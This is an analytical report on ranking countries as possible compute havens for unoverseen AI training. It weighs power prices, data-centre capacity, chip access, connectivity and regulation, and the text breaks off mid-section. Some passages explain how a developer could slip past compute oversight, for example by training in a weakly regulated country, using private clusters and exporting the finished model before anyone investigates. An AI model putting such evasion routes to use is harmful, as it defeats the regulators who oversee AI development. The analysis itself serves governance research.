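# Ranking countries as possible compute havens by power price, data-centre capacity, connectivity and regulation

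## What a compute haven is and how countries can be ranked

A compute haven is a country where a developer could train a large AI model without effective oversight, and so avoid rules that would apply elsewhere. "Compute" means computing power. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it uses more computing power than any other part of building the model. A country can be a compute haven without its government intending it. The government may have no law on AI, may have a law but nobody to enforce it, or may not know what tenants of the country's data centres are running.

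The idea of a compute haven follows from compute governance, the oversight of AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are too easy to copy to control well, whereas chips are physical objects. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a big building that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can count them and work out how much computation they perform. A small number of firms dominate key steps in making them. Governments can use these facts to see who is building what, influence who gets computing power, and stop work that breaks the rules.

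It is easier to find a data centre than to learn what it is being used for. A satellite photograph can show the roof and cooling plant, but not whether the machines inside are training a model or streaming films. Somebody has to ask the operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving data-centre operators roughly the role that banks have in fighting money laundering. They would keep records, verify their customers' identities and, in some cases, cut customers off. Operators already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. These are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate its size, but not to learn what data went into it.

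All of this depends on a legal duty, and the power to impose that duty on a data centre lies primarily with the state where it is located. If that state does not impose it, the operator has no reason to look and nobody to report to. Heim and colleagues concede that unless many countries adopt such a scheme, AI work may move to countries with less strict oversight.

Malaysia came close to this description in the middle of last year. According to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025), the country's Strategic Trade Act did not then list servers with Nvidia's AI chips as controlled goods, so local operators could in principle rent computing to almost any client, including Chinese firms trying to get around American export restrictions. The data centres were built openly and on a large scale. Investment since 2021 had passed $43 billion, and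 data centres were projected to take more than half of peninsular Malaysia's electricity demand by 2035.

### The comparison with offshore finance

The word "haven" suggests a comparison with tax havens, which Nussbaum (2023) takes seriously in *Offshore*. He expects AI firms to split their activities across countries so that each part falls under rules that suit it, which financiers call jurisdictional arbitrage. In his example, a Bermuda holding company licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Investigators then need every government in the chain to cooperate, and countries that compete for this business have a reason to keep their rules loose.

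The comparison works well for contracts and company registers but badly for buildings. An owner can move a shell company with some paperwork, but a data centre needs a site, a grid connection and racks of chips, so its owner cannot quickly move it abroad if a new minister starts to scrutinise it.

Nussbaum's partial answer is that ships are also huge and easy to track, and their owners still register them in Panama or Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid costly safety and labour rules. But a ship can sail away from a port whose authorities might detain it, while a data centre stays within reach of one country's police and grid operator for its whole life. Its host government therefore has a hold over it that Panama lacks over a tanker in the Pacific.

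That hold lasts only until training ends, because a trained model is a file that the developer can then copy out of the country over a cable. So the developer needs officials to overlook the run only until it finishes. A government that investigates afterwards still has authority over the building, but the model has left the country. Customers who rent computing can also switch to another country from one year to the next, even where the data centre's owner cannot move.

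Research on tax havens can help identify which countries to worry about. The Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) defines a secrecy jurisdiction as a country that helps people "escape or undermine the laws, rules and regulations of other jurisdictions", with secrecy as the main tool. The network, a campaigning research group, treats this as a matter of degree and refuses to draw up a blacklist. It finds that the greatest risks come from major financial centres rather than small islands, and has ranked the United States first (that is, worst) since 2022. Similarly, a large host of computing with moderately weak rules could matter much more than a microstate with no AI law and a single server room.

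### Kilowatt-hours, megawatts and surplus

A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) a thousand megawatts. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. Engineers give the size of a data centre in megawatts, and utilities charge for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $8.76 million to its owner's annual bill. Judging whether that is large compared with the cost of the chips requires a financial model like the one in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

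A data centre's IT capacity is the power available to its servers. This is less than the power the site takes from the grid, because some goes to cooling and some is lost. A site that takes 130 MW from the grid might have an IT capacity of 100 MW. Published figures mix the two measures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a McKinsey estimate that European data centres will grow from about 10 GW in 2024 to 35 GW by 2030. Those figures are for IT load, so demand on the grid would be higher.

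A country's installed capacity, which is what all its power stations could produce together under ideal conditions, is a poor guide to how much power a newcomer could buy. Surplus power is the electricity the country can generate and deliver beyond its own demand in every season. Suppose a country has 3,000 MW of hydroelectric dams. In the wet season they produce 2,800 MW and the country uses 1,200 MW, leaving 1,600 MW. In the dry season they produce 1,500 MW and the country uses 1,400 MW, leaving 100 MW. A data centre that runs all year can count on only 100 MW, or less if the line to the site carries less.

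### What to measure

The obvious criteria for a compute haven are cheap power, data centres, network links and weak regulation. All four can be measured roughly, but each can be misleading.

Countries' power prices are best compared by what a large industrial customer pays per kilowatt-hour, including grid charges and taxes. National averages are misleading because a buyer of 100 MW negotiates its own price. The price should be shown alongside the country's surplus power in megawatts, because a very low tariff is of little use to a new data centre if the country has winter blackouts and no power to spare.

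A ranking should measure data-centre capacity as IT capacity in megawatts and state whether each project is operational, under construction or announced. The stage matters because announcing a project takes only a press release, and only operational sites can host a training run today. For the other sites, the time to power (the time from a project's approval to when its chips are running) shows how soon they could host one.

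Connectivity can be measured by the capacity of network links (in gigabits per second), their delay (in milliseconds) and the number of independent routes out of the country. Independent routes matter because a single cut cable can isolate a site that depends on it. The connection a developer needs depends on how they train. A developer who trains in one building needs the network only to bring data in and take the model out. A split training run, in which several distant data centres train one model and exchange updates only occasionally, needs a connection that stays reliable throughout the run.

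Regulation is the hardest of the four factors to score because it has no natural unit. A researcher can grade each country on a fixed set of questions: whether a law in force obliges anyone to report a large training run, whether it covers the data-centre operator as well as the developer, whether an agency has the staff and powers to check, and whether that agency has ever used those powers. The scale is reversed compared with most country rankings, since a high score means weak oversight and the country in first place most needs attention.

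A fifth condition, missing from this list, is that the country must be able to get the chips. This may decide more cases than any of the others. Sastry and colleagues count the concentrated supply chain among the main reasons why compute governance is feasible. It also works against a would-be haven, because a country with cheap power and no regulation still can't train models without chips. Most of the relevant chips need an export licence, which is a government's permission, usually that of the United States, to ship them to a given country or buyer. The best measures of access are licences granted and chips known to have arrived, but the data on both are patchy, and smuggling makes them less reliable.

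### Turning measurements into an order

A search for "compute haven" found no published ranking of countries, though one may exist under another name. The closest source is a dataset in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, which covers 775 data centres outside the United States. It helps with one of the criteria but does not rank host countries.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the usual manual for building such a ranking. The OECD is a club of mostly rich democracies, and a composite indicator is a single number made from several measurements. The handbook sets out ten steps, from defining what to measure, through choosing data and filling gaps, to testing and presenting the result. Several of these steps are especially hard when ranking compute havens.

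Filling gaps in the data can distort a ranking. Analysts often replace a missing value with an estimate, such as the average of the other countries. The countries whose governments publish least about their data centres are likely to be among the interesting ones, and an average would make them look ordinary.

Normalisation, which puts cents, megawatts and milliseconds on a common scale, is another. The common min-max method gives the lowest value in the group 0 and the highest 100, with everyone else in proportion:

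score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The scale is reversed for prices, because lower prices are more attractive. One very large value can make the other countries' scores almost identical. If the largest host has 40,000 MW and the rest have under 500 MW, the rest all score about 1 out of 100. The worst country in the group also always scores 0, even if what it has would be adequate.

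The next step is to set weights, the share of the total score that each criterion receives. The OECD handbook states plainly that these are value judgements, whatever statistics go into them. It demonstrates this on an old United Nations index of technological achievement, with eight indicators for 23 countries. With the same data, Norway ranks twelfth under equal weights, sixteenth under weights that experts derive by comparing the indicators in pairs, and fifth under a method that gives each country the weights most favourable to it.

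Most people also misread the weights in an average, which set how many points on one factor make up for a point lost on another. If power price has a weight of 40% and data centres 20%, one extra point on power makes up for two lost points on data centres. Such a trade-off is reasonable in some fields, but here it implies that cheap enough electricity can make up for a missing data centre.

The Financial Secrecy Index avoids some of this by multiplying. The Tax Justice Network grades each country's laws on 20 indicators to get a secrecy score from 0 to 100, and measures its share of the financial services that countries sell to non-residents, the global scale weight. The current formula is:

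index value = (secrecy score)³ × (global scale weight)^(1/3)

Doubling the secrecy score multiplies the result by eight, while doubling the scale multiplies it by only about 1.26. The designers chose this because a few financial centres are far larger than the rest, and simply multiplying the two numbers would have ranked countries almost entirely by size. In a separate 2026 index of property ownership that uses the same formula, the Tax Justice Network ranks the United Arab Emirates, with a secrecy score of 100, just above the United Kingdom, with a score of 80, although the British commercial property market is more than six times as large.

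The Financial Secrecy Index's formula could be adapted to compute havens by replacing secrecy with weak AI rules and financial services with IT capacity. This might work tolerably for comparing countries that already host a lot of computing, but it works less well for those that host little. *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018* (Becker and Saisana, 2018) found that for countries with a small scale weight, the scale affects the result much more than the secrecy does. With megawatts in the formula, a country that went from 0.1 MW to 0.8 MW would double its index value, though neither amount is any use for a large training run. The formula also does not account for power, cables or chips.

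### Two invented countries

Suppose Aldia has very cheap power, good cables and no AI law, so it scores 95 for power price, 90 for network links and 95 for weak regulation. It has no data centres, so it scores 0 for data-centre capacity. Borva is middling at everything, with 55 for power price, 60 for network links, 50 for weak regulation and 55 for data-centre capacity. Which country is more likely to be a compute haven today?

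With equal weights, Aldia averages 70 and Borva 55, so Aldia ranks first even though nobody can train a model there. Adjusting the weights does not help much, because Borva would move ahead only if data-centre capacity made up more than 41% of the total weight.

A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so uneven scores lower the result. The OECD handbook gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another that scores 6 on all four measures. Both have a plain average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. For the invented pair, the geometric mean is 0 for Aldia and about 54.9 for Borva, which ranks them in the sensible order.

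The geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If Aldia opens one small facility and its data-centre score rises from 0 to 1, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 30. At a score of 12, it overtakes Borva. That score could represent a large data centre or a very small one, depending on which other countries are in the sample.

The handbook also describes methods that allow no compensation. In the simplest version, the analyst compares countries in pairs and asks which one leads on more criteria. Aldia beats Borva by three to one, so this method also gives the wrong answer.

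A gate is cruder than any of these: it is a condition that a country must meet to stay in the ranking, whatever its other scores. The comparison of outcomes below uses an illustrative gate of 100 MW of operational IT capacity and assumes that Borva meets it.

| Method | Aldia | Borva | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 70 | 55 | Aldia |
| Criteria won in a direct comparison | 3 | 1 | Aldia |
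| Geometric mean | 0 | 54.9 | Borva |
| Gate of 100 MW, then average | excluded | 55 | Borva |

Suppose the United States refuses every licence to export chips to Borva, and no chips reach it by other routes. The table doesn't change, because chip supply is not among the four criteria, so Borva still tops the two sensible rows even though it cannot train a large model. Adding a second gate that excludes countries without a supply of chips would remove Borva from the ranking.

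Gates suit this subject because most of the conditions are requirements. A training run needs some minimum of power, servers and chips, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Weak oversight is also a gate because it is part of the definition of a compute haven. A country whose regulator inspects large training runs and can stop them does not qualify, however cheap its electricity. A developer with enough money can pay more per kilowatt-hour, so price should affect a country's rank without excluding it. Network links need only a low gate for a run in one building, but a higher one for a run split between sites.

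A gate of 100 MW excludes a country with 99 MW and keeps one with 101 MW, though no overseer should care about the difference. Moving each threshold up and down shows which countries this affects. The choice of threshold is a judgement, because it depends on how large a training run the overseers worry about. Still, unlike a weight of 25%, a threshold of 100 MW is a claim about the world that an engineer can dispute.

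A country's result at a gate also applies only to the date of the assessment. Aldia fails today on something that money can build, and because its other three scores are already excellent, a few years of construction could be enough for it to qualify. Investment in server halls will not help the country with the dams, because it will not put more water in its rivers in the dry season.

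## How much cheap electricity is worth to a data centre

Whether cheap electricity would attract a developer to a country depends on what a data centre costs and earns there. In June, the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, published a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that estimates both for ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model assumes the same data centre in each country, a 100 MW facility built on an empty site and filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The owner is a hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that run cloud computing on the largest scale) and pays for the site out of its own profits.

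### How the model works

To estimate income, Phillips-Robins and colleagues start from a rental price of $10 an hour per chip, a little below the cheapest on-demand offer they found in May, and assume the chips are busy 70% of the time. At full capacity, this brings in nearly $200 million a month. In their model, rents then fall as better chips come out. The owner replaces the chips every four years, and each new generation is about as profitable as the last.

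The costs are servers, the building, cooling and electrical equipment, maintenance, staff, taxes and electricity, at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States. The owner either waits for a grid connection or runs gas turbines or engines on the site (power "behind the meter") until the connection arrives. The headline results are the average of these two cases.

The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, discounting them at 6% a year after inflation because a dollar received later is worth less. It then adds a terminal value, an estimate of what the business is worth after those twelve years, at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total, called the life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for the American site.

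### A year's delay against dearer power

To see which inputs matter, Phillips-Robins and colleagues change them one at a time for the American site.

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
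| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A year's delay reduces the site's value by about 5.5%, a larger loss than if the electricity price doubled. The figures for shorter delays are slightly uneven because the model discounts by whole years, so one more month can push the chip purchase into the following year and raise the site's value.

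The cost of delay comes almost entirely from discounting, because the owner still earns the revenue, only later. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million, which is close to the model's figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a company that trains its own models also falls behind competitors while it waits, which would probably add to the cost of delay.

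Electricity costs less than 5% of the American site's revenue, a small share because the chips are so expensive. Bank of America estimates that IT equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre. The model uses a lower share of about 70%, based on figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Servers cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour reduce only the smaller, non-IT part of the capital cost, and land is about 1% of the total.

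### The country order

The UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada are third and fourth, and India is fifth. France, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom come next, and Germany is last. The order closely follows time to power, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the other countries it is two to three years.

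Small changes in these times alter the ranking. The United States would drop to fifth with another year's delay, and India would rise to second if it built a year faster. The model leaves out the twenty-year tax holiday India has announced for foreign data-centre operators, because it was not yet in force in June. The holiday could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars and, in an optimistic case, put India ahead of the United States.

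The basic ranking also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues add scenarios for the Gulf. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, non-IT costs rise by 10% and insurers charge 0.5% of the capital cost a year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a long war, construction takes a year longer, non-IT costs rise by 20% and insurance rises to 1%, which puts the UAE sixth, 7.8% behind. An 18-month delay, apparently with no other costs, would leave it fourth, so insurance and higher non-IT costs explain part of the UAE's fall in the long war.

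The build-time estimates rest on much more evidence for the United States than for other countries. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 23 large sites from Epoch AI's database and dropped three that had no start date. The other 20 averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are getting longer and the database may favour fast projects. The estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India comes mainly from two projects by one company, Colt. The UAE estimate comes largely from one campus, Stargate UAE, whose first phase may not be complete until January 2028. They describe their confidence in the estimates outside the United States as moderate to low.

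The project timelines also leave out the site search and early permits, which can take years. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW data centre there, while the estimate for India uses about three and a half years for its projects in Mumbai and Chennai.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100 MW site in the UAE with one in the United States and finds that total costs are similar and energy is cheaper in the United States. This supports the idea that the UAE's appeal has little to do with cheap power. The comparison leaves out connection times, the main reason for the UAE's lead in the Carnegie ranking.

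### Converting cents into months

A constant draw of 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity costs about $70 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $22 million at 2.5 cents, a tariff found in Kazakhstan. The data centre in the model earns the $48 million difference in roughly a week when it first reaches full capacity.

That comparison slightly understates the value of cheap power, because the saving recurs every year while a delay happens once. Rents also fall as the chips age, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect monthly revenue to drop into the tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips. By then, $48 million could equal a month's revenue or more.

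Life-cycle values give a better comparison. In the model, the loss rises in proportion to the electricity price, so each cent is worth about $59 million over the life of the site. Each month of delay costs about $45 million. The 5.5-cent difference between the two tariffs is worth about $320 million, so this owner would be indifferent between a country with 8-cent power and one with 2.5-cent power that took about seven months longer to get a site running.

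Seven months is much less than the 20 months that separate the UAE from Germany. In the long-war scenario, the 1% insurance premium on a site that costs $4.4 billion to build is $44 million a year, which would also offset nearly all of the saving from the cheap tariff.

Price matters a lot more where power is expensive. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At $59 million a cent, the extra 15 cents would cost a British site almost $900 million, about twice the cost of taking ten months longer to start running. So I don't think time matters most for every pair of countries.

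 The candidates for a compute haven mostly have cheap power, though, and only a few cents separate them.

These figures suggest how to weight price against time to power. Suppose tariffs among the candidates range from 2.5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and time to power ranges from 22 to 42 months. Going from the worst value to the best is then worth about $320 million for price and $900 million for time. If the weights are proportional to these amounts, price gets about a quarter of the combined weight. Surplus power remains a pass-or-fail requirement, so it needs no weight.

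*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering a site across the continental United States. It counts the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power as part of the cost of each kilowatt-hour. With this adjustment, solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network, which avoids some conversion losses, are the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants arrive faster. Without it, they are rarely the cheapest. Direct current saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, over the usual alternating current, which implies that the direct-current power costs around 40 cents, roughly five times the American grid price.

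If developers will pay a lot to start early, strictly requiring countries to have surplus grid power could wrongly exclude a sunny country with a weak grid, where a data centre could run on its own solar panels. The panels would need so much land that the host government would almost certainly notice the site.

In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask where in 149 countries new data centres would go if developers built them near abundant power and sent the computing work there over fibre-optic cables. They note that large data centres take one to two years to build, while new transmission lines take four to eight. Their preferred locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, which match the top of the Carnegie list fairly well.

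### A second cost estimate

Epoch AI has also modelled the annual cost of an American data centre with 1 GW of IT capacity, without estimating its revenue. Once the price of the servers and buildings is spread over their lifetimes, the site costs $8.5 billion a year. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site runs at 71% of capacity, and it draws 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the servers. The annual electricity bill is therefore:

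1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $83.40 per megawatt-hour ≈ $590 million

Electricity makes up 7% of the site's total yearly cost. At 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill would fall to about $180 million and the total by about 5%. The lifespan of the chips affects the total far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

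This confirms that electricity is a small part of the cost, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues took their capital costs from Epoch AI.

### Lower revenue and older chips

The case for speed depends on high profits. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises the life-cycle value by 8.5%. If the same ratio holds when revenue falls, the $10 billion value is in effect $17 billion of revenue minus $7 billion of costs, and lower rents reduce only the revenue. A year's delay costs about 5.4% of the site's value, so the cost of delay falls as profits shrink, while the electricity bill stays the same.

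The table below applies this to the 5.5-cent difference, which is worth about $320 million throughout. The last column uses the same price and time ranges as before.

| Revenue compared with the model | Life-cycle value | Cost of a year's delay | Delay that 2.5-cent power makes up for | Price's share of the joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | $10.0 billion | $540 million | 7 months | 26% |
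| 10% lower | $8.3 billion | $450 million | 9 months | 30% |
| 30% lower | $4.9 billion | $270 million | 15 months | 42% |
| 50% lower | $1.5 billion | $80 million | 4 years | 70% |

These extrapolations are rough, but the direction is clear, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues also say that power costs matter more when profits are lower. If revenue were only 11% lower, doubling the electricity price would cost as much as a year's delay. Giving electricity prices a low weight therefore assumes that computing will stay scarce and expensive.

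interface's *From Chips to Grids* reports that clusters with many clients typically use only 30 to 40% of their capacity, about half of what the Carnegie model assumes. Revenue need not be 50% lower as a result, because customers still pay for chips they rent and leave idle. Large training runs also keep the hardware busy. Newkirk and colleagues put the average power draw of a server during training at 70 to 80% of its rated maximum.

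The price of electricity also matters more when the owner has already written off the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings and other equipment cost $14 billion per gigawatt, which is about $1.8 billion a year over their lifetime. If the servers cost nothing, electricity rises from 7% of the annual cost to about a quarter, leaving aside staff and upkeep.

For a developer who rents older chips, the effect is smaller. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* quotes a training budget that assumed a rent of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, based on server figures from Newkirk and colleagues. Power that is 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper then saves about 6 cents an hour, or 3% of the rent. If the rent fell to 50 cents an hour, the same saving would be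 more than a tenth of it.

A country without American export licences may have to use less efficient chips, which makes the price of power matter more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares a Huawei system with Nvidia's GB200 rack. The Huawei system draws about four times as much power for nearly twice the computing speed, so each calculation takes roughly double the electricity. But it also costs about $8 million, against $2.6 million for Nvidia's, so cheap power saves only modestly more relative to the purchase price. Paying 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 would save 3.6% of that price a year on the Huawei system and 2.8% on the Nvidia one.

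### Developers the model does not describe

The ten countries include none of the candidates known for cheap hydropower, such as Paraguay, Iceland, Norway and Ethiopia. Applying the model's figures to these candidates assumes that an owner there could raise money at the same 6% and find the same equipment and skilled workers. Qu and colleagues instead add a risk premium for each country and exclude regions where investors may not get their money back. A dam's spare output also needs lines and transformers to reach a data centre, and in North America the wait for a large transformer now averages more than two years.

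The owner in the model wants a good return over twelve years, but a government that builds a site for strategic reasons may not. Its loss from a year's delay could be far more than 6% if it fears falling behind a rival, or far less if it is content to wait.

A developer who wants to avoid oversight may need computing for only one training run. Running at a constant 100 MW for six months takes 438 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $35 million at 8 cents each and $11 million at 2.5 cents. At the model's starting rents, the chips would cost about $1.2 billion over the same period. If the landlord passed on the whole saving, the lower tariff would save the developer $24 million, or about 2% of the chip rent, so the developer is unlikely to choose a location for its cheap electricity. The developer needs a data centre that already has both power and chips.

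## Where AI computing capacity is and what has moved it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power of AI chips sold since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% is in all other countries combined. The estimate uses customs records and Chinese production figures.

The 18% of AI computing capacity outside the United States and China still amounts to about 3 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 17.1 million. Researchers use this unit to measure mixed stocks of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same computing speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need a little over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW each. At that rate, the AI chips outside the United States and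 China need about 2 GW.

It is much harder to say which of those countries have them. Several groups have tried to count them, and their results differ enough to change a ranking.

### Cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first attempt to map rentable AI chips by country. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that customers select by name when they rent computing. For each region, the researchers checked the provider's website and ordering pages to see which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent.

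They found 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately), and 101 of the regions offered at least one of the chips. Seventeen countries, the "Compute North", had the A100 or H100, which are suitable for training. Another thirteen, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. They called the rest of the world the "Compute Desert".

Most of the countries known for cheap power had at most one region with any of the five chips. Paraguay, Kazakhstan, Iceland and Ethiopia had no regions from any of the six companies. Norway and the UAE had regions, but none with these chips, and Saudi Arabia had one region with V100s.

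The Oxford group later repeated the census with nine providers, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the new census found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips, and South Africa the only African one. The first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers have withdrawn them or the researchers no longer count chips that old.

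The OECD has adopted the method, which is cheap and uses public information. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many. A region with fifty chips counts as much as one with fifty thousand. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a figure.

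The census also leaves out private clusters, which companies build for their own use. Meta trained its first two Llama models on one. This is a serious omission in a search for compute havens, because a developer who wanted to avoid attention would probably prefer a private site to a public cloud that publishes its prices.

### Supercomputers, planned sites and ordinary server halls

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, including private clusters. A system qualified if it had at least 1% of the computing speed of the largest one at the time. The United States had about 75% of the sample's total computing speed and China about 15%. The researchers estimate that the sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so a small country's share could depend on whether one company announced its system.

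The table compares the results of these counts.

| What is counted | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, later census | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Speed of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Computing power of AI chips since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |

China had more regions than the United States in 2023, and other countries had half of the total. But China is far behind the United States in computing power, and other countries have less than a fifth of the total. The ranking needs to use computing power rather than the number of regions. The fall in China's share from 15% to 10% does not show a trend, because the two figures come from different methods.

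Some published rankings also seem to count unbuilt data centres. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which uses Epoch AI's supercomputer data, puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world total. A chart on Voronoi (2025) ranks the UAE second in the world, with 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips, but each chip would have to be as fast as about 120 H100s. Both rankings most likely include the computing power of planned campuses, some of which have no chip numbers in the data.

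Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data from the same source more carefully. They describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds and show planned clusters in a separate chart, which leaves out China because they have too little information about its projects.

Counts of data centres are even less useful. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most data centres were built for websites, company records and video. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the power draw of AI hardware at up to six times that of conventional racks. The newest AI racks draw much more than that and need liquid cooling. An ordinary data centre usually lacks the wiring and pipes to support them. Its owner can convert it, but that takes time and sometimes a new grid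 connection.

Customs records have a different weakness because they can miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A count based on imports could therefore credit Malaysia with chips that are now in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the computing power there.

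### Who operates the data centres

A country with weak AI rules may be less of a haven if an American company runs its data centres, because a foreign operator brings some of its home government's influence with it.

The best evidence on operators comes from Richardson and colleagues, who compiled their 775 projects in 2024. They asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the results by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Since few projects publish chip numbers, the researchers use investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

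| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | close to 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run few of the projects, including many of the expensive ones. Their share is 48% of all investment, the headline figure, and 75% of investment with a known operator. The higher figure would be a better estimate of their overall share if the unidentified operators resembled the known ones, but they may well not, because Amazon and Microsoft usually announce what they build.

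The Chinese figures are probably too low, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, because public information about sites in China is patchy. The search question may also have favoured projects with government backing or a famous partner. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest campuses in the Gulf were announced.

Among countries where American or Chinese operators were identified, 26 had only American companies and eight had only Chinese ones, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Five had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. US officials overseeing AI computing have an American company to contact in each of the 26 countries. The eight countries with only Chinese operators have very little AI computing so far.

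Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This is close to the American share by location, but it includes chips that these companies keep abroad. It is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, because most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. For example, a Chinese developer can rent American chips from a Singaporean company in a Malaysian building, which a table of owners would not show.

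### Do data laws move data centres?

These counts show where capacity is. What happened after earlier changes in the law can help predict where it might go if some countries tightened their AI rules.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, study laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. Their data on data-centre openings come from a commercial property database and cover 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They had a language model read each country's privacy law and grade its transfer rules from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). A human reviewer independently graded 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them.

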